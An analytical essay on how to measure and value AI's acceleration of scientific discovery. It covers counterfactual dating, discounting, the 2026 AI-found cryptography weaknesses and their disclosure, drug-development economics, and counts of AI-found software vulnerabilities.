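All four measures need a time for research without AI, but some discoveries don't have one. None of the 50 chemists found the best reaction conditions, so no acceleration factor exists for that target. If people give up after 100 experiments and an algorithm succeeds after 50, the factor is at least 2, but it could be 2,000. Analysts can leave such cases out or enter the lowest possible value, but both choices understate AI's contribution where people were least able to match it. Questionnaires have the same problem, because a research group that would never have thought of an idea can't say how many months it would have needed.

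Leaving out failed searches has the opposite effect. Suppose the company with 1,000 compounds gives up after 50 tests. It finds the right compound 80 percent of the time, and those successful searches take 25.5 days on average, which looks almost 20 times as fast as 500.5 days. With the failures included, the average search takes 30.4 days, and dividing the total time spent on all searches by the number of successes gives 38 days per discovery. That figure is fair for a company that can move on to another equally promising list. But for patients who need this particular compound, the relevant figure is still 125.5 days, because someone has to keep testing when the compound isn't among the first 50.

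Published results probably leave out many failures. Only about 40 percent of the 111 studies of self-driving laboratories that Adesiji and co-authors examined had tried to benchmark performance, and the rest might have looked worse. Kosmos's developers similarly describe seven runs that led to discoveries, but warn that repeated runs may not reach the same ones. A full account would divide the time and money spent on all runs by the number of useful findings.

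The measures also don't account for the choice of problem. A laboratory that switches from ten-year problems to one-year problems will appear to discover things ten times as fast. Agrawal and his co-authors describe a related choice between a problem with good predictions and many competitors and one with weaker predictions and few competitors. The search may be shorter on the crowded problem, but a rival would probably have solved it soon anyway, so the world gains less time. If an AI persuades a biologist to abandon a hopeless project in its first week, it may save years of work without producing a discovery that could be timed. Mitchener and his co-authors acknowledge that their tests don't show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to lead to something interesting.

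Finally, someone has to check the results. In the basic search model, a positive test is always right, but Kosmos is often wrong. Experts checked 102 statements from three of its reports and found 79.4 percent accurate. The figure was 85.5 percent for statements based on data analysis but only 57.9 percent for those that interpreted the results, which are often the most important. A typical run produces three or four accounts of discoveries with about 25 claims each, so around 15 to 20 claims will be wrong, with no indication of which ones.

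At two hours per claim, the time Mitchener and his co-authors allow for an analysis, checking every claim would take 150 to 200 hours, or about a month of work. That would reduce the 4.1 months saved to about 3. At eight hours per claim, checking would take about as long as the work that Kosmos was supposed to save. A scientist could check only the most promising claims, but choosing those also takes expertise. The title of Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes validation as a new bottleneck in science. Checking is fastest where a computer can do it, as with a formal mathematical proof. In such fields, people can rely on an AI's answer soon after the AI produces it, whereas in biology that may take years.

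## What an earlier discovery is worth

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one. He argued that a discovery is worth only what is gained by having the information sooner, which can be far less than the information itself is worth. Bostrom thought that even a slightly earlier result could be worth a great deal if people put it to use at once. If the result is useful only for developing more theory, the gain is large only when that further work is important and urgent.

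### A price for the years gained

Let B be the benefit per year, Δ the time gained, and r the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a benefit counts for less the later it comes. With the discovery, people receive B from today onwards. Without it, they would receive B from the counterfactual date onwards, Δ years from now. After that date the two worlds are the same, so the discovery is worth only the discounted benefits of the years in between:

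V = ∫₀^Δ B e^(−rt) dt = (B/r)(1 − e^(−rΔ))

Suppose a new catalyst saves industry $1 billion a year and arrives 20 years early, while a vaccine saves $10 billion a year and arrives 2 years early. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the catalyst's early arrival is worth about $15 billion and the vaccine's about $19 billion. The catalyst's early arrival is worth about a fifth less even though it gains ten times as much time.

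The discount rate affects this comparison, but no rate makes the catalyst worth ten times as much as the vaccine. At 0 percent, each discovery is worth $20 billion. At 7 percent, the vaccine is worth about $19 billion and the catalyst about $11 billion.

Discounting also sets a ceiling. The table gives the value of a discovery with a benefit of $1 billion a year, at 3 percent.

| Time gained | Value |
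|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.0 billion |
| 5 years | $4.6 billion |
| 20 years | $15.0 billion |
| 50 years | $25.9 billion |
| 100 years | $31.7 billion |
| Nobody else would ever have found it | $33.3 billion |

When the time gained, Δ, is only a few years, the value is close to B times Δ, so an error of one year matters a lot. Beyond a century, even a very large error in Δ hardly changes the value.

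### Estimating the counterfactual date

Economists can often estimate B afterwards from sales or health records. The counterfactual date is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the world in which the discovery didn't happen. The closest evidence is multiple discovery, where two or more people find the same thing independently.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by two or more people, including the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. The sociologist Robert Merton reported in 1961 on a study of 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had more. Merton suspected that many discoveries with one known discoverer would have had others if the first announcement had not stopped their work. A scientist who reads a rival's paper on the same discovery usually drops the project,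 and historians find no trace of it.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's figures with blind chance. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples, about 184 apples will be grabbed by two people and 61 by three. This is close to Merton's counts of 179 discoveries made by two people and 51 made by three. Another 368 apples will be grabbed by only one person. These are 58 percent of all the apples grabbed, and each would have stayed on the tree without that person. But Merton's list includes only multiple discoveries, so it can't show whether single discoveries are as common as the comparison predicts.

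More recent counts rely less on historians' choice of famous cases. Michaël Bikard's *Idea Twins* (2020) describes a program that looks for papers that later authors repeatedly cite in the same bracket as the source of one finding, and it found more than 500 recent cases. The method can find obscure discoveries, but only when both teams published.

A multiple discovery shows that more than one person could have reached the result at the time, but a count of multiples is a much weaker guide to how many years the average discovery gained. Suppose news of a result takes a year to spread, and within that year a second team independently reaches 10 percent of the results. If every result is equally likely to be found by a rival in any year, the average wait for a second discoverer is about 9.5 years. But the count would also be 10 percent if a tenth of the results had a rival six months behind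 and the rest had no rival for a century, and the average wait would then be about 90 years.

The value of the discoveries differs greatly between the two cases. When rivals have a constant yearly chance λ of success, the benefit in any year counts only if none of them has succeeded yet, and the expected value works out as

V = B / (r + λ)

With B at $1 billion and r at 3 percent, an average discovery is worth about $7 billion in the evenly competitive field and about $29 billion in the field where most discoveries have no close rival. Two fields with the same count of multiples can therefore differ fourfold in the average value of a discovery.

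When the time gained is uncertain, using its average also overstates the value, because each further year adds less than the one before. If a rival is equally likely to be 1 year or 39 years behind, the average is 20 years, which is worth $15 billion in the table. Averaging the values for 1 year and 39 years gives $12 billion.

Priority races provide actual dates for when a rival reached the same result. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer and Elisha Gray's both went to the US patent office about the telephone on 14 February 1876, so without Bell the telephone would hardly have come much later. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied modern races in *Scooped!*, using a database in which biologists deposit protein structures. The database records the date of each deposit and keeps the details hidden until publication, so a losing team's date is known even if it finished just before the winner's paper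 came out. The losers usually published anyway, and received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners.

The gap between the winner's discovery and the runner-up's is a reasonable first estimate of how much sooner the winner made the discovery available to everyone else. It may be too short, because rivals hurry when they know they are in a race, and the runner-up might have taken longer without one. It may also be too long if the runner-up slowed down after hearing of the winner's discovery.

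Races between laboratories are a poorer guide to how much time AI saved. If two laboratories use similar AI models and finish a week apart, the week measures what the winning laboratory added, even though both might have needed another ten years without AI. Estimating the time saved by AI would require a race between a team that uses it and an equally good team that doesn't, and such races will become rare as more scientists adopt AI.

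### From discovery to use

Gregor Mendel published his rules of heredity in 1866, and Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns published the same rules in 1900. The 1900 date is one of the clearest counterfactual dates in the history of science, and it puts the time gained from Mendel's discovery at 34 years. But hardly anyone used his work during those years, so the world gained almost nothing from having it early.

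The Δ in the formula therefore has to be the time gained in use. If every discovery waits L years before anyone benefits, with or without AI, then the years gained stay the same but all of them come later:

V = (B/r) × e^(−rL) × (1 − e^(−rΔ))

At a 3 percent discount rate, a ten-year wait reduces a discovery's value by 26 percent. The vaccine in the earlier example would then be worth $14.4 billion, slightly less than a catalyst that factories could use immediately, so the ranking would reverse again.

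An earlier discovery loses much more of its value when the wait that follows it ends on a fixed date. If scientists find the vaccine in 2030 instead of 2032, but the only factory able to make it opens in 2035 either way, patients gain nothing. An earlier discovery can also delay another one. Trial centres for new drugs can all be full, and a compound that arrives two years early may then take another's place. The gain is the value of having the first compound sooner minus the value lost by delaying the second.

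Penicillin shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, doctors in Oxford treated their first patient with the purified drug in 1941, and American factories were producing it in bulk by 1944. Had Fleming noticed it in 1926, soldiers might have had penicillin two years earlier. But if the timing depended mainly on when the Oxford chemists took an interest and on wartime demand, soldiers would still have had it in 1944.

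### Further discoveries and substitutes

Some results have no direct use but let other people make discoveries sooner. Suppose a theorem brings forward three inventions by a year each. The inventions arrive ten years after the theorem, and each is worth $2 billion a year. Bringing one of them forward by a year is worth $1.97 billion when it arrives, or $1.46 billion discounted back to the date of the theorem. The theorem, which nobody paid for, is therefore worth about $4.4 billion.

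This calculation holds only if the theorem was all the inventors lacked. Biologists studying CRISPR in the 1990s also lacked viral DNA sequences to compare with it, so an earlier theory alone might not have helped them. When an invention needs two earlier results, it arrives a year sooner only if both do. There is then no correct way to divide the year between the two results, and analysts who credit each with the full year count the same benefit twice.

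If nobody else would ever have made a discovery, Δ is infinite, but with a positive discount rate the value is still finite. It reaches its maximum of B/r, or $33 billion for a benefit of $1 billion a year. This relies on the doubtful assumption that B lasts for ever. If a better catalyst replaces the one in the example after five years, the benefit stops then, and the discovery is worth $4.6 billion even if nobody else would have made it for centuries.

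Without a given discovery, people would often have found a substitute rather than made the same discovery later. If one painkiller had not been developed, chemists might have developed another that worked nearly as well. B should then be the difference in value between the two drugs, which may be a small fraction of what patients pay for either. Close substitutes are less common in formal mathematics because a theorem is either proved or not, although a weaker theorem is sometimes enough for the people who need it.

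### Moving all progress forward

The formula gives the value of one discovery in a world that otherwise stays the same. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), by the philosopher Toby Ord, considers the value of moving all progress, including science, institutions and morals, forward by a year. The method comes from a related chapter by Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*. He plots how good life is at each moment and takes the area under the curve as the value of the future. The value of a change is then the area between the old curve and the new one. The formula for a single discovery also measures an area between two curves, but with later years discounted.

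Ord argues that humanity will end at some point, and that the value of advancing progress by a year depends on what determines when. This is an objection to the view that, if life keeps improving, the advance seems plainly good because people in every later year are better off.

For example, suppose quality of life is 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 in five successive years, for a total of 60. Now suppose we skip the first year.

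- If an asteroid ends the history on a fixed date, people live through 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. The total is 65, because a year at 15 has replaced a year at 10.
- If people destroy themselves with a technology they reach after the year at 14, the end also comes a year sooner. They live through 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the total falls to 50.

In the case of self-destruction, the advance always does harm, however fast life was improving, because people lose one year and get nothing in its place. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. He complains that historians and economists who praise progress rarely ask this question, although none of their evidence about past improvements settles it.

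A discount rate can hide the problem. At 3 percent, a loss of $1 trillion in 200 years counts as about $2.5 billion today, so almost any early benefit outweighs it. Economists have a good reason to discount money, because people can invest it and because it matters less to them as they get richer. Ord objects to discounting well-being merely because it comes later. He argues that someone who favours faster progress only because they discount future well-being is taking from people in the future to benefit people now.

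Faster progress might make humanity safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (cited in the forum thread *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*) that it shortens the time people spend at each dangerous stage of technology, and that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Their result holds only if governments act on that willingness. It also applies poorly to dangers that come from the act of inventing something, since people run that risk once, however soon the invention comes.

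Bostrom has since considered the timing of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from the standpoint of those who exist whatever is decided. His paper, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), likens building such a system to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today will die of age or illness on a roughly fixed schedule, so each may gain a great deal from an early cure, and Bostrom finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Ord's calculation also includes everyone who would have lived later, and much of the disagreement is over whether to count them.

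For many of the values he tries, Bostrom favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This separates the date of discovery from the date of use and treats the lag between them as something people can choose.

Ord distinguishes a general advance from differential progress, in which people speed up some fields relative to others. Nearly every real discovery is differential. It advances one field while courts, schools and safety research stay where they were, so whether it does good can depend on whether the safeguards it needs are already in place.

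### The cryptography findings of late 2026

A steady harm enters the formula as a negative B. A discovery that costs the world $1 billion a year and comes two years early does about $1.9 billion of damage. Code-breaking is harder to enter because the same discovery helps both the people who repair a weakness and the people who exploit it.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model in July 2026 to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The attack cut the effort needed to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. No working system depended on it, so nothing needed repair. If the same attack had been found a few years after banks and browsers adopted HAWK, it would have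 been an emergency. Nearly all the benefit of the early discovery came from getting the result before adoption, whereas the formula assumes that the benefit builds up steadily year by year.

The world is replacing its older encryption with post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because engineers are still choosing what to install. His one exception was that AI might undermine all of the hard mathematical problems that codes could be based on.

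Anthropic's next results concerned those replacements. Two of the new American standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm for some of the underlying problems. Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published it two weeks later. Their report, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concluded that at the sizes in use the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far out of reach. The attack matters because, at larger sizes, making the keys longer adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. The outside cryptographers expected someone to improve the attack soon, but still advised organisations to continue switching to the new standards, since a far smaller quantum computer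 could break the older systems.

Other findings in the same release strengthened the case for lattices without the special structure that the attack exploits. The work was therefore mostly useful to designers, who learned of it while they could still act on it, and publishing it openly did little harm.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced more worrying discoveries on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had told the American government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

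By then the government had reportedly tried to slow the work. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), a news agency story, cites a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes the request as a wish to confine such work to tightly defined teams in close contact with the NSA, so it may have been narrower than a full suspension. The companies don't mention a pause in their statement. They argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, a point they credit to Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography.

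The day before, Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) had distinguished disclosing discoveries carefully from slowing discovery down. She supports giving defenders time before publication, but she doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories, and thinks cryptography is strong because people have openly tried to break it for decades. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the laboratories have an obvious interest in continuing their work, so their authority should not count in the argument's favor.

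The argument is about when events would otherwise have happened. For example, a repair might take four years from the day defenders learn of a weakness, and attackers might find that weakness on their own in 2031.

| What happens | Repair complete | Attackers have the method | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory finds it in 2026 and keeps it secret | 2030 | 2031 | 0 |
| After a pause, the laboratory finds it in 2029 | 2033 | 2031 | 2 |
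| The laboratory finds it in 2026 and the method leaks in 2027 | 2030 | 2027 | 3 |

With these invented dates, carrying on is better than pausing if the chance of a leak is below two in three. The result depends on the attackers' date staying at 2031 during the pause. If attackers mostly learn from American models and papers, a pause would delay them too, and the case for carrying on would be much weaker. Goldwasser's argument about borders is that a pause wouldn't delay them much.

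Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for her view. But it isn't clear from their statement whether the weaknesses were the same, and both companies have models stronger than most rivals can use. To estimate how far behind the attackers are, an outsider would need to know the date of each discovery and the effort it took. The companies are reasonably withholding their exact timelines, because the same details could help an attacker.

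How long the repair takes matters as much as when the discovery is made. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a June 2026 government memo requires American agencies to protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Agencies have until 2035 for the rest. Some equipment may never change over, because owners can't always update the chips that check whether a device's software is genuine. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA told owners to plan to replace such hardware where necessary.

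News of a weakness can lead people to repair it sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have moved up the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. If everyone could repair a weakness within a year, there would be no years of exposure in any of the three cases in the table, and it would matter far less whether the laboratory paused.

Even a quick repair protects only new messages. Attackers can copy encrypted data now and keep it until they can read it, a danger one security executive raised with MeriTalk. If an attacker in 2026 copies a medical record that should stay private until 2050, a repair in 2027 comes too late, and the record stays private only as long as nobody hostile makes the discovery.

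## Drug development: speed against the rate of success

A promising compound helps patients only after it passes clinical trials, and most compounds fail. An AI could shorten the search for a compound by years and still leave patients no better off if the compound fails. Time to discovery could therefore overstate the value of AI progress in drug development.

### From target to approval

Researchers usually begin by choosing a target, a protein that they think drives a disease. They look for molecules that act on it, improve the most promising ones, and test the best in cells and animals. In phase 1 trials, doctors give the drug to a small group of people to check whether it is safe. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether it works, and phase 3 repeats that test in hundreds or thousands of patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether to approve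 the drug.

The averages below are estimates for 2000 to 2018 from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). The last column is calculated from the pass rates.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost per drug tested | Drugs that pass | Drugs needed per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trials | 31 | $11.8 million | 68% | 11.8 |
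| Phase 1 | 17 | $7.1 million | 60% | 8.0 |
| Phase 2 | 27 | $21.0 million | 36% | 4.8 |
| Phase 3 | 26 | $89.3 million | 66% | 1.7 |
| FDA review | 16 | $2.6 million | 88% | 1.1 |

The stages add up to 9.8 years. For a drug that succeeds, the work before trials accounts for 6.8 percent of the money spent. But a company pays for about 12 early projects for every approval, which raises the share to 27 percent. Including the cost of tying up that money for many years before the company can sell anything raises it to 40 percent. The figures for work before trials are the least certain, because Sertkaya and colleagues took them from a ratio in an older study, whereas their trial costs come from actual contracts.

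Estimates also differ over when a project begins. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) cites an estimate of 4.5 years for discovery, 1 for preclinical testing, 6.5 for trials and 1.5 for approval and launch, which makes discovery a third of the total.

### Faster or more accurate

Suppose one AI halves both the time and the cost of the work before trials. A second AI is no faster, but it picks better drugs, so the failure rate falls by half in each of the later phases, from 64 to 32 percent in phase 2 and from 35 to 17 percent in phase 3. The table applies both changes to the figures above, using an annual cost of capital of 11 percent, the rate Sertkaya and colleagues used.

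| Per approved drug | Today | Faster AI | More accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 11.8 | 11.8 | 4.9 |
| Years from start to approval | 9.8 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Spending | $454 million | $385 million | $249 million |
| Spending plus cost of capital | $822 million | $633 million | $417 million |

The more accurate AI saves at least about twice as much money as the faster one. The faster AI saves money mostly by making the work cheaper. If it shortened the work without making it cheaper, the total in the last row would fall by 3 percent.

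The difference also matters to patients. Today 100 projects produce 8.5 approved drugs. The faster AI delivers the same drugs 1.3 years sooner, for 11 extra years of use in total. The more accurate AI delivers 20.3 drugs, or 11.8 more. If all the drugs are equally useful, better accuracy is worth more as long as each additional drug arrives at least a year before someone else would have supplied it. But measuring the time from start to approval for successful projects would show a gain of 1.3 years for the faster AI and none for the more accurate one.

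Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, compared the effects of faster, cheaper and better decisions at each stage and also concluded that the clinical success rate matters most. They complained that AI research had concentrated on how to make a given compound and neglected the question of which compound to make.

Using their figures, Szalay calculates in *AI in drug discovery*, an essay for the OECD, that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step would halve the cost of a project. With the figures in the first table, the same change saves about a third. Szalay, who works for an AI drug company, adds that the earliest stages are an exception, because running fewer experiments there saves more than reducing failures.

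### What a better test is worth

Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold, even though research tools became much faster. The number of compounds a chemist could make in a year grew about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) built a model to explain how drugs could become more expensive to develop while the tools improved.

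The model depends on predictive validity, the correlation between how well compounds do in a laboratory test and how well they do in patients. Each compound has a test score Y and a result in patients R. Both follow bell curves, and their correlation is ρ. The company selects compounds that score at least y, and a compound works if its result is at least r. Then

chance that a selected compound works = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

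Testing more compounds lets the company be more selective. If it needs one compound, it can set y so that only the top thousandth pass when it can test 1,000, or only the top ten-thousandth when it can test 10,000. The table applies the formula to a collection in which 1 compound in 100 would work.

| Correlation with results in patients | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
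| 0.2 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |

With a correlation of 0.4 and 1,000 compounds, the chance of success is 14 percent. Testing ten times as many compounds raises it to 21 percent, while raising the correlation to 0.5 instead raises it to 23 percent. With a correlation of 0.2, testing a hundred times as many compounds adds only 2 percentage points, less than raising the correlation to 0.3 would. Scannell and Bosley found that, across much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 could outweigh a tenfold and sometimes a hundredfold increase in testing. Many people in the industry would consider an improvement of 0.1 small or impossible to detect.

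Several weaker tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In another of their examples, a company must screen 14 compounds to find one that works if it uses a single test whose results have a correlation of 0.9 with results in patients. It must screen 33 if it uses two tests with correlations of 0.7, and 70 if it uses three with correlations of 0.6. A second test can even make the selection worse if its results closely match the first test's but correlate poorly with results in patients.

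Scannell and Bosley suggest that predictive validity fell over the decades because laboratory models that closely resemble a disease lead to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases for which they have only poor models. This hypothesis is difficult to check, since nobody can give thousands of untested compounds to patients to measure the correlation between laboratory and clinical results.

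Evidence suggests that some common animal tests are weak guides to whether a drug will succeed in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of treatments for acute injuries, followed 83 drug therapies that had gone from small rodents to human trials. Only 3 were new drugs that won approval for the use tested in the animals, and 4 others did so with qualifications.

This matters for AI because one of its most obvious advantages is the number of compounds it can screen. Szalay estimates that laboratories can screen around a million molecules and computers between a billion and a million billion. In Scannell and Bosley's model, that advantage is worth little if the computer predicts only whether a molecule will bind to a protein and if binding to that protein has little to do with curing the disease.

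### What AlphaFold changed

DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best-known AI system in biology, helps chemists find molecules that stick to a target. It has predicted the shapes of essentially all human proteins, and a chemist who knows a target's shape can design a molecule to fit it. In the second part of their review, Bender and Cortes-Ciriano called AlphaFold a very important development for protein folding, but wrote that the crucial questions about whether a drug is safe and effective in the body remained unchanged.

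Those questions are harder for AI partly because there is so little data to learn from. Bender and Cortes-Ciriano compared ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures that helped AI learn to recognise objects, with a list of 1,036 drugs labelled for their potential to damage the liver. The liver labels are also less reliable than a picture label such as "cat", because a drug's effect on the liver depends on the dose, the patient and what else the patient is taking.

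Approval figures can't yet show how much AlphaFold has helped. At the average pace, a drug project that began in the early 2020s, when AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins appeared, would finish in the mid-2030s.

### How AI-designed drugs have done

AI companies reach a candidate molecule sooner. Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to an optimised molecule for rentosertib, its drug for a lung disease, compared with the usual 4 to 5 years, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery: from algorithmic foundations to clinical translation*. The 4 to 5 years is an industry norm, since no other team worked on the same target without AI.

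Results in clinical trials are more mixed. *Redefining drug discovery* cites a 2024 analysis which found that 24 AI-generated molecules had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023. Of these, 21 succeeded, or 88 percent, compared with 40 to 65 percent historically. In phase 2, the success rate was about 40 percent. That is higher than the usual industry rate of 29 percent given in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, but other estimates of the usual rate are also about 40 percent. The AI figure for phase 2 also comes from only about ten trials, and four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 17 and 69 percent.

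The cancer review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible reason for the difference between the phases. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how the body absorbs and clears it, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI seems to have improved the molecules more than the choice of targets.

Even the phase 1 result may partly reflect the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied much of the data themselves.

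If the phase 1 improvement is real and the other pass rates stay the same, the share of projects that end in approval rises from 8.5 to 12.4 percent, and spending per approved drug falls by 13 percent. This fits the Boston Consulting Group's conclusion, which ProMarket describes as a positive but modest net effect.

Several AI companies have also had setbacks common in drug development. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of clinical failures, lists a Recursion drug with limited efficacy, an Exscientia programme that the company stopped after seeing a competitor's data, and a BenevolentAI drug whose failure led to job cuts.

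Rentosertib is the furthest along of the drugs for which AI picked both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20.3, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. The phase 3 trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks.

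Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in that trial on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well, in late 2029 or 2030. Trials and review would then have taken eight or nine years from the start of phase 1 in 2021, compared with an average of about seven in Sertkaya and colleagues' figures. AI saved roughly three years at the beginning, but longer trials and review may offset one or two of them.

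Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. After 16 weeks, more than 35 percent of patients who took it had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate with an existing pill, Sotyktu (BioSpace, *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*). The FDA should decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI (AIAIAI.FYI, *AI drug pipeline tracker*, 2026).

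The tracker also describes a dispute over whether zasocitinib belongs on the list, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. The drug is weak evidence that AI can identify what to target in a disease, since Sotyktu acts on the same protein and doctors already knew that blocking it helps. But it suggests that a better molecule can help patients a great deal. A success rate would not capture this, because it counts a drug that clears the skin of a third of patients the same as one that does so for far fewer.

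### When speed and success go together

Speed and success aren't always alternatives. Amodei argued in his essay that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The usual rule for planning a trial is

patients per group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. For an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, a trial needs 256 patients in each of two groups. An effect twice as large needs only 64. If doctors recruit 20 patients a month and follow each for a year, the first trial takes about 38 months and the second about 18. An AI that found drugs with larger effects would therefore shorten trials without speeding up anything in the laboratory.

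Regulators also need to know about side effects, and a small trial reveals less about them. If a drug harms 1 patient in 100, the chance of seeing no case is 8 percent when 256 people take it and 53 percent when 64 do. The time saved may therefore depend on how much uncertainty a regulator will accept, which is likely to be more for a fatal disease than for psoriasis.

Better organisation can shorten trials too. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* assumes that a combined phase 2 and 3 trial takes 37 months, based on a trial for the nerve disease ALS in which several drugs share sites and procedures. Running the two phases one after the other typically takes 6.7 years. The combined trial would therefore save about 3.6 years, more than the 2.25 years saved by halving a 4.5-year discovery stage.

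A better model of a disease could improve both speed and success. If it predicted which patients would respond to a drug, a company could drop bad candidates before trials and test good ones on the people most likely to benefit, in whom the effect would be larger. AI programs already forecast trial results with some success. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study whose programs, given one drug that won approval and one that didn't, would identify the approved one about four times out of five. But the programs relied partly on earlier trial results and the sponsor's record, which are useful to an investor but don't help a chemist decide which molecule to make.

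The time taken to find a candidate would show none of these gains. The time from start to approval would reflect shorter trials, but it leaves out the projects that failed. Time to discovery can reflect both shorter trials and failed projects if it is measured from the first attempt to treat a disease until a drug works, including every failure in between, but that can take decades.

The phase 2 success rate is available much sooner. It is most informative for targets that no earlier drug has proved, because those trials test the AI's choice of biology as well as its chemistry. Evaluators would need more than 90 completed trials, about nine times as many as the 2024 analysis had, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the rate from 36 to 50 percent.

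Researchers could check predictive validity even faster. Scannell and Bosley recommend assembling standard collections of drugs whose effects in people are known, and running laboratory tests on them to see how well the results match those effects. Researchers could test an AI's predictions the same way within weeks. They would need to use drugs whose trial results came out after the AI's training, because the AI might otherwise score well only because its training data included the results.

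## Counting discoveries in mathematics, software security and algorithms

A computer can often check a security flaw or a formal proof within days, while showing that a drug works in patients takes years. Researchers can therefore count discoveries in these fields almost as they happen. In August 2026, METR gathered all the public records of discoveries it could find in software security, mathematics and algorithms. It looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when its researchers thought the effects of AI might begin to show.

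This design avoids arguments over how much credit AI deserves, because a speed-up appears in the series whether an AI worked alone or helped a person. But it assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that mistakes probably remain. METR found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software flaws, a likely acceleration in mathematics that is hard to measure, and no clear acceleration in the improvement of algorithms.

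### Flaws found and flaws used

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could exploit. Public catalogues number each reported vulnerability, which makes counting easy. The table gives some of METR's figures. The 2026 counts cover only part of the year.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 | Counted up to | Marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 15 |
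| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 18 |
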